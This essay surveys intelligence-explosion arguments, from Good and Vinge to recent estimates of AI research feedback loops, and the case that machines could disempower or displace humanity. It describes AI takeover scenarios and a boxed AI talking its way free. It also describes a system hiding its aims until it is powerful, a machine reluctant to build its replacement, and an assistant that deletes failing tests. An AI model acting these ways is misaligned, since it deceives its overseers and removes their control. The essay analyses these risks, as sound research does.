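# Human disempowerment and displacement after an intelligence explosion

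## Intelligence explosions and the idea that humans could be displaced

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s and hoped that such an explosion would rescue humanity from its problems. Later writers concluded from the same premise that a civilisation growing at the speed of machines could disempower people, or deprive them of the land, energy and infrastructure they live on, and keep growing after they are gone.

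For decades, the argument about intelligence explosions concerned computers that nobody knew how to build. As of late 2026, AI companies report that their own systems do a growing share of their research, and in September 2026 a group of scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly warned of an intelligence explosion. Its likelihood remains disputed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they disagreed widely about its probability.

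### What the terms mean

In its plainer sense, the term "intelligence explosion" describes only the pace of AI progress and the reason for it. A company would be in the early part of an intelligence explosion if its AI systems made as many advances in a month as its human staff used to make in a year, and each advance made the next one come sooner. Some definitions also include the outcome. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use the term for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Under the plainer definition, an explosion could stall well before AI reached that level.

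*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for better or worse. Systems that did nearly all office and laboratory work would qualify, even if AI progress never sped up.

*Disempowerment* means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its own circumstances or over the course of civilisation. For example, people might live comfortably while AI systems decided every law, budget and treaty, and no vote or protest changed the result. *Displacement* is more physical. It means that AI systems and machines replace humans, and the infrastructure that serves humans, while civilisation continues. This would happen if, for example, solar fields and data centres took over the world's farmland, and the human population dwindled while the machines multiplied.

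An *AI takeover* is the active seizure of power by AI systems against the will of humans, as when the systems that run a country's military networks lock out its officers and keep control. The usual explanation for why an AI system would do this is *misalignment*, a difference between what the system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. Misalignment can also be trivial, as when a coding assistant that is incapable of a takeover deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program.

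An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of the potential for a good long-term future, by extinction or otherwise. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count, even if it killed no one.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing, who had broken German codes with Good during the Second World War, voiced the worry first. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, though Turing did not say how it would become so intelligent. He wrote that even if people kept control by switching off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

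In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point Good expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before.

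That short essay already contains much of the later debate. Good foresaw unemployment, because the main machines would design cheap and efficient robots, and overpopulation, because medicine would eliminate disease. He thought the machines would need to give political and economic advice to offset the problems caused by their existence. He noticed that a "selfish" machine might not want to design its replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. He also wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to solve them.

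The most quoted version came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good opened by saying that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, remarks that writers who repeat the passage often drop this condition. He takes the condition to mean that Good did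 not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves.

Good also argued that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a man could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He was replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way.

Much of the argument follows from his definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at machine design. Whether improvement then accelerates depends on how hard the next improvement is. Suppose that each machine works twice as fast as its predecessor. If every new design takes the same amount of work, each generation arrives in half the time of the last. If every new design takes three times as much work as the last, each generation takes 1.5 times as long, and progress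 slows down even though the machines keep getting better.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that diminishing returns could offset feedback, but they expect feedback to be stronger, for two main reasons. First, by the time someone writes the crucial software, there may be more than enough hardware to run many fast copies of it. Second, humans are probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence, since they are just the first species clever enough to produce a technological civilisation. Both points are plausible, but neither measures how quickly research problems get harder.

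A second gap lies between AI that equals people and AI that surpasses them. The philosopher David Chalmers made this step a separate premise. According to the summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, he held that human-level AI leads to something better if people reach it by a method they can extend. Programming and machine learning seem extendible. Copying a human brain into a computer might not be, because a person could make a faithful copy without knowing how to make a more intelligent brain. But Chalmers thought that even such a copy would soon lead to an extendible method.

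Good later changed his mind about the outcome of an intelligence explosion, but not about the mechanism. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note to accompany an award. Barrat, who obtained a copy from Good's former assistant, reports that Good now suspected that "survival" in his famous first sentence should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

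### How acceleration became a danger

Five years before that note, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge credited Good with the mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but faulted him for not following it to its worst consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the sort Good described would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He called the start of this runaway process "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the world would stop working.

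Vinge spends much of his essay arguing that people could not keep such machines in check. Laws against building them would fail because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else builds them first. Locking the machine up would fail too. Vinge compares it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over a few years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free. Rules built into the machine's mind might work, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

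Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. He also repeated a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that comes close to the idea of displacement: given powerful enough technology, governments might decide that they no longer need citizens. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs as the Singularity approached. He admitted that he could describe the world after it only by analogy, chiefly to the rise of humans among the animals. He also described how the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and progress would level off before an intelligence explosion began.

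The early forecasts deserve less trust than the arguments. Good guessed 1978 in his first essay, and in his 1965 paper, in a passage Vinge quotes, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Both of Good's forecasts were wrong, and Vinge's range ends in about four years. Good's errors don't refute claims about what would happen once such a machine exists, but they show how easily clever people misjudge when it will be built.

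Vinge had said little about why a superhuman machine would harm anyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who worked with the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), explained how it could do so without hostility. Humans need scarce resources to survive, and AI systems may have other uses for those resources. A superintelligent system with robots and access to data networks could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found that using this energy elsewhere served its goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive. Such a system might also behave well until it became powerful, because its makers would destroy it if it revealed its aims too early. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the system's goals would set no limit on its energy use and that it would have no moral or practical reason to leave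 people a share.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave these ideas their most systematic treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation, would be useful to systems with very different goals. The second thesis is called instrumental convergence. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), a short article by Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, names recursive self-improvement (Good's mechanism) and "computing overhang" (the glut of idle hardware that Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind) as two things that could make the passage from human to machine control sudden. A sudden transition is more dangerous because people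 correct most of their mistakes by noticing them and trying again, and a fast enough transition leaves no time for that.

### The chain of claims

The claim that an intelligence explosion could end in disempowerment or displacement joins five claims together.

1. AI automates AI research.
2. Research speeds up, first in AI and then in other fields.
3. Industry follows, as better technology and capable robots let factories build more factories.
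4. Humans lose economic, political or physical ground.
5. The loss becomes permanent.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. AI systems might do most of the work in a laboratory while progress remains slow, because experiments need chips and time. Toner and colleagues expect capabilities to expand rapidly only if no lasting bottleneck appears. Research might also speed up a great deal while industry lags behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but with far larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

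The fourth claim does not follow from the third either, since faster industry could just as well make everyone rich. It needs an explanation of why people would lose control of events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers one by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology advances ten times faster, but human thought, elections and treaty negotiations do not speed up, so people have much less time to consider their most important decisions. Bad decisions need not be permanent, however. Populations have lost power to kings, armies and empires before and have often won it back. The fifth claim is that this time they would lack the means to do so.

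Someone who gave each claim a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 33 per cent. But that figure covers only one route to disempowerment, and others skip some of the claims. Jan Kulveit and colleagues have described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. This needs no seizure of power and no intelligence explosion, only AI that becomes steadily cheaper and better than people at the jobs that give them influence. An AI takeover might come before industry has grown, if a system gained control of existing computers, weapons or institutions and built its factories afterwards. Misalignment is not necessary either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns of a human takeover, in which whoever controls obedient superintelligent AI uses it to rule everyone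 else.

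## How displacement differs from the collapse of a civilisation

People have lived through the end of many states and empires, and their descendants have often built new ones, as Europeans did after the fall of Rome. Survivors of a collapse can rebuild because nobody else is using the things they need. After a displacement, a growing civilisation would be using those things, so past recoveries are not a good reason to expect humanity to recover from an intelligence explosion.

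### What scholars mean by collapse

In ordinary use, a collapse is a large and lasting loss of a society's population, production and organisation. Later writers often start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's narrower definition, which *The risk of climate ruin* reports as a rapid and large loss of "sociopolitical complexity". This means, roughly, how many different ranks, trades and institutions a society has, and how far a central authority holds them together. When a society loses complexity, differences in rank shrink, people give up specialised work and the central government can no longer enforce its laws. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* adds that less information and fewer goods move around, and that people invest less in monuments, literature and literacy. In severe cases the population shrinks and people abandon their settlements. A "rapid" loss can still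 take decades, as historical collapses tended to.

The geographer Jared Diamond defines collapse as a drastic fall in human population, in complexity, or in both. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide its members with food, housing and security, past a threshold below which the society no longer functions.

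In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at the University of Cambridge, calls the societies that collapse "Goliaths". A Goliath is a collection of dominance hierarchies, in which some people rank above others and enforce their rank with violence. In Rome these included the imperial government and the power of masters over slaves, men over women and rich over poor. Kemp rejects the usual term, "civilisation", as vague. He also considers it propaganda, because the first so-called civilisations practised human sacrifice, patriarchy and war.

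Kemp's choice of word matters because a Goliath can fall while its people survive. One of his examples is the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan, whose early rulers were fairly autocratic and practised large-scale human sacrifice. Archaeologists see signs of what was probably an internal revolt. The city survived, but they find no trace of rulers afterwards, and the houses are surprisingly equal in size. An announcement of a talk by Kemp, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), states his general view strongly: collapses have usually been good for most people, though he expects that to change. *Navigating polycrisis* also suggests that some supposed collapses were adaptations to hard conditions.

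### Why past collapses were regional and often followed by recovery

Premodern societies often collapsed. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* puts their median lifespan at around 200 years. But each collapse was limited to one region. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century while the eastern half lasted another thousand years, and the collapse of the Maya cities in the ninth century did not affect China. Ancient societies depended on local harvests and slow transport, so a failure in one had few ways to spread to the others.

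Most people in these societies also grew food, and they could go on growing it after the state stopped collecting taxes. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examines yearly records of building activity and climate over eight centuries in the south-western United States. It finds that these societies systematically lost resilience before they collapsed. The five upheavals in the data were also transitions, in which people took up new beliefs, social practices and styles of art and architecture. The evidence comes from a single dry region with unusually good records, but it fits the wider pattern of people surviving the collapse of their institutions.

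Kemp's account of how states arose suggests why new ones kept appearing. He names three conditions: a resource that rulers can easily see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a small group can monopolise, such as bronze swords; and "caged land", which people cannot easily leave. People in Papua New Guinea began farming about as early as those in Egypt, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which spoil quickly, and they never formed a state. The fall of a government in Egypt or Mesopotamia did not change the crops or the rivers, so the next ambitious ruler found much the same conditions as the last.

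Recovery from a collapse today would not necessarily be easy, because far fewer people can produce their own food than in the past and supply chains span many countries. According to the publisher's summary of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, a collapse of the present global system would probably last longer and be more dire than any before it.

### Growth with a shrinking human part

In a displacement, production and organisation grow while the human part of them shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the world produces 100 units of output before the event and people control all of it.

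| | Total output | Share that humans control | Output that humans control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Collapse | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Displacement | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Severe displacement | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

In the collapse, output falls by 90 per cent and people control everything that is left. In the displacement, output rises a thousandfold and people keep a thousandth of it, so they hold exactly as much as before, and ten times as much as the survivors of the collapse. But someone or something else now holds 999 times as much as they do, which leaves them in a poor position to win a dispute over a river or a law. The last row shows how such disputes might end, with people holding a tenth of what they would have had after the collapse, in a world that produces ten thousand times as much as the collapsed one.

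Even the outcome in the last row is not a collapse by Tainter's definition, because the machine economy would have more specialised roles, larger flows of goods and information, and perhaps tighter central control than any society in history. Under Diamond's definition, a drastic fall in the human population would be enough to make it a collapse. The definition based on food, housing and security is harder to apply, because the civilisation would have an enormous capacity to provide all three but might not provide them to people. A historian who relied on total output or the number of cities would conclude that the civilisation was flourishing.

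The usual warning signs of collapse would be of little use in detecting displacement, because production, infrastructure and administration would all improve. People would have to track who controls production and who benefits from it.

### Three endpoints and three arguments

Displacement is a process, and it can stop at different places. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three extreme outcomes that writers on AI often run together:

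- In **human extinction**, no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- In **irreversible civilisational collapse**, people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human civilisation.
- In **permanent human disempowerment**, people have lost their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

A displacement that left people with a comfortable 0.1 per cent would count as the last of these if they could never regain their influence. One that took all the land and energy they live on would drive them extinct.

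Each outcome needs its own argument, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why people in places as different as cities and remote islands would all die. Someone who predicts an irreversible collapse can grant that many people survive, but has to explain why they could never rebuild. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment need not predict a disaster, but has to explain why people who handed decisions to AI could not later take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to change the arrangement, so delegation alone does not prove permanent disempowerment. They also warn that failure to recover by some date does not show that a loss is permanent.

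Their accounting shows what goes wrong when the outcomes are lumped together. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* any of the three endpoints, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a probability of 10 per cent and that humanity would avoid all three endpoints in 80 per cent of such cases. The risk of reaching an endpoint through catastrophe is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent probability that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total risk is 5 per cent. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of that total, including the risk of peaceful displacement.

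An analyst also cannot estimate the chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints separately and multiply the results, because the same failure may cause several endpoints at once. If people had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each endpoint, multiplication would give them a 73 per cent chance of avoiding all three, but the true figure could be as high as 90 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. Their framework cannot show how large the danger is, but it makes it harder to mistake an argument that AI could do great harm for an argument that it could end humanity.

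Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord classify existential catastrophes differently. In 2013, Bostrom listed four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology. This class includes collapse without recovery. In a flawed realisation, civilisation reaches that level but in an irredeemably bad form. In a subsequent ruination, it reaches that level in good condition but later ruins its prospects. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses three classes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

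Ord puts unrecoverable collapse in its own class, while Bostrom includes it in a broader one. Displacement fits best under Bostrom's class of flawed realisation, because technology keeps advancing. In Ord's scheme, it would be a dystopia if people survived and extinction if they did not. Sienicki and Sienicki's term "disempowerment" implies less than "dystopia" about how bad life is, and it covers people who are content but have no say.

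The schemes also differ over whose future is at stake. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes as broader than humanity. Under that definition, if a machine civilisation replaced people and had a good future, this might not count as an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species, and they accept that someone who counts successors would need a different classification.

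### How hard extinction would be

Extinction requires more than either displacement or collapse. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They tried to refute it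 by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, since even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, but they could not rule it out.

The team also listed four things an AI system would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without that support because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

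Extinction is linked to displacement because an AI system that outlasted humanity would have to run, repair and supply itself without people, so it would already need at least a small machine economy. Before such an economy exists, an attack on humanity would also be an attack on the workers who keep the system's power stations running.

Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios his RAND team studied could happen by accident. This is reassuring about those dangers, but the team's question was too narrow for the finding to carry over to displacement. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that machines could deprive people of the energy they live on without any wish to kill them. Nobody would need to hide such a process or hunt down survivors, though the economy would still have to spread into nearly every place where people can live.

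### Why survivors can recover from a collapse

Suppose a disaster kills nine people in ten and brings down every government. The survivors must first stay alive for a few years. Unless the disaster ruined the land, each of them has on average ten times as much farmland, housing and scrap metal as before. Many will lack the skills to use it, and some places will do much worse than others, but people in different regions can try different approaches, and only some of these have to succeed.

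The survivors also don't have to rediscover what took their ancestors millennia to find out, such as that germs cause disease or that a turning magnet produces a current. Books survive, and so do machines they can copy and people who remember how to run them. This knowledge decays if nobody uses it, so it helps most in the first generations.

Then the survivors have to organise, which is easier because no outside power is using the best land or has a reason to stop villages from joining into towns. Armed bands may threaten a village, but the bands are survivors too, with the same shortages.

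After that, recovery is mostly a matter of time. A group of 5,000 people that grew by 1 per cent a year would reach eight billion in about 1,400 years. At a more typical preindustrial rate of 0.1 per cent, it would need about 14,000 years. Survivors can recover even this slowly if nobody takes the world in the meantime. Other obstacles are more serious. For example, industrial societies have used up most of the easily reached coal and ore, so survivors might have to industrialise in another way.

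A working machine civilisation could remove each of these advantages. The land might be under solar panels or data centres. The most important knowledge might be in systems that people cannot inspect, or depend on factories that they do not control, which would leave engineering textbooks of little use. People would also have a stronger rival, and even if it were not hostile, they could not resettle land that it was using.

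The machines would also become harder to challenge the longer people waited. A human population growing at 1 per cent a year doubles in about seventy years, while a machine economy that doubled every ten years would grow 128-fold in that time.

Displacement could be harder to reverse than a collapse that kills far more people, but it would not necessarily be permanent. The machine civilisation might set land aside for people, honour their property, run into trouble of its own, or even help people regain what they had lost. Anyone who claims that the loss would last for ever has to explain why none of these things would ever happen, and the size of the machine economy is only part of that explanation.

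### Mixed cases

AI might also cause an ordinary collapse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She attributes this view to Bostrom and to Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms would gradually weaken society until a trigger caused a collapse from which it could not recover.

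Kasirzadeh illustrates gradual collapse with a scenario set in 2040. In it, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, and few new ones have replaced them. None of these problems would end a civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

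Her scenario needs no intelligence explosion and no AI system that seeks power. It also leaves no machine civilisation behind, since the AI systems depend on the same grids and institutions as everyone else. It belongs in the collapse row of the table above. Her survivors would have land and no rival, so the claim that the collapse would be "unrecoverable" is the part of her hypothesis that most needs support. The interacting harms could explain why a society falls, but not why nobody could rebuild it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that her feedback loops only make matters worse.

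A machine economy could also displace people from most work and then fail. For example, automated farms, lorries and power stations might supply everyone for three generations until a shared fault stops them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such failures spread through ordinary infrastructure, where communications depend on electricity, logistics on communications, and food and health care on logistics. They add that backup systems and alternative suppliers can contain the damage, but in this case few of either might remain under human control.

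If the machines stopped, the survivors would get the land back and have no rival. But unlike Roman farmers when their empire fell, hardly any of them would know how to grow food by hand, and they might have few tools or seeds that worked without the machines. The first years would probably be far deadlier than those of a collapse today. In the long run, however, people's prospects might be better than if the machines had kept running, because the power that had displaced them would be gone. How many lived to benefit would depend on whether their societies had preserved the old skills and kept some equipment that worked without the machines.

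A failed takeover could end in much the same way. An AI system might seize control of computers and weapons but be unable to replace the engineers who maintain its power supply. By Vermeer's reasoning, it could not drive humanity extinct, and it might not survive the collapse it had caused.

### What a silent sky says about displacement

The difference between collapse and displacement would also matter to a distant astronomer. Our galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. This is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. One proposed answer is that civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after they develop powerful technology, and AI is an obvious candidate for that technology.

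Collapse could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, but an AI takeover is a poor explanation if the AI keeps growing. A civilisation that collapses stops transmitting, whereas one displaced by its machines still exists, with a different population. If the machines kept seeking energy and materials, they would build around their own star and then around others. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so machines spreading at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Large structures around stars would block starlight and give off waste heat, which astronomers could detect.

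Suppose that a thousand civilisations arose in the galaxy before ours and that AI displaced half of them. The galaxy's silence would then require all five hundred machine civilisations to have stayed small or hidden, because a single exception could have changed the whole galaxy within a few million years. Takeover by AI therefore makes the silence no easier to explain than it would be if the original inhabitants had survived and expanded.

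Collapse is only a slightly better explanation than displacement for why we see no alien civilisations. Almost every civilisation would have to collapse before spreading to other stars, and none of them could ever recover enough to try again. A simpler explanation is that civilisations are very rare.

The argument has two weak points. First, machines might not expand, perhaps because their goals required little energy, or they might use energy so efficiently that astronomers would miss them. Second, if expanding machines take over every world they reach, people could only have evolved in a region that no such machines had reached. Because of this selection effect, people would see an empty neighbourhood however common machine civilisations were elsewhere. The silence is therefore only weak evidence that AI usually ends civilisations, or that displacement could not happen on Earth.

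## How automated AI research could accelerate itself

A machine economy that outgrows its human owners would need much better technology than exists today. Writers who expect such technology soon usually begin their argument with the automation of AI research.

Automation could speed up AI research in two ways. First, cheap artificial researchers would add a great deal of labour, making progress jump to a higher speed. Second, if that progress kept adding labour, the speed would keep rising. Good's argument depends on the second effect, which is much harder to establish.

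### The software feedback loop

In a *software feedback loop*, AI improves AI algorithms and training methods, and the better AI improves them further, without new chips. For example, an AI company that has stopped buying chips could have its AI systems propose changes to its training methods, write the code, run the experiments and keep whatever works. Some changes would let the company train a better system on the same chips. Others might halve the computing power needed to run a system, so that chips that used to run a million copies could run two million. The company would then use the improved systems for the next round of research.

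The software loop can run quickly because a company can use new software almost as soon as it works. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes this loop from two that involve hardware. AI could design better chips, or help to build and run more chip factories. These loops are slower because construction and manufacturing take time. The chip factory loop is part of a wider industrial explosion in which automated factories build more automated factories.

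In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues warned of an intelligence explosion and estimated how large an automated AI research workforce could be (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). They start from the roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. On a set of AI research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

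The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it might need more, because AI systems often do better when they compute for longer. The first ones to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computing needed to fall soon afterwards, as software becomes more efficient.

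### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

A larger workforce does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson express the balance between these two effects as a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort on the problem to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient. A new capability counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would.

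Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. To double software efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the chips run twice as many researchers. Compared with the previous doubling, the next one therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

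times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Research per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 30, 60, 120, 240 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 30, 21, 15, 11 |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 8 |

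Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. In every row, improvements get harder to find, but when *r* exceeds 1 the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Taken literally, the formula implies that at *r* = 2 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 102 days, which is impossible. In practice *r* would fall as software approached the limit of what a fixed number of chips can do, reaching zero at the limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above human level. One of their reasons is that companies will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

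Progress could also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today, which comes from better chips and higher spending as well as better software. But the thirtyfold improvement would start from systems already good enough to replace AI researchers.

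### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet measure *r* for a fully automated laboratory, so analysts estimate it for human research instead. They compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers in a field. Most of the estimates Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
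|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for image recognition, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant of these to modern AI. It covers 2012 to 2022, when the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. They calculated the last estimate themselves by dividing a typical improvement in algorithms of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they advise readers to treat it with great caution.

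Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate, because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements that companies make to a system after its main training. Each could double *r*, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. But researchers had more and more chips throughout the period, and some of the progress attributed to the researchers may have come from the chips. Assuming a fixed number of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long. Their evidence therefore shows that a software-driven explosion is possible, but not that automation would lead to one.

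Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the third lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of the central values that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and ignore limits on chips and data. On those assumptions, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half of full automation.

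The formula above gives 82 per cent for the same average, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. The numbers that Chan and colleagues average imply that it makes research 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, since they point out that extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the speed, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the choice between these assumptions matters much less than whether *r* is above 1.

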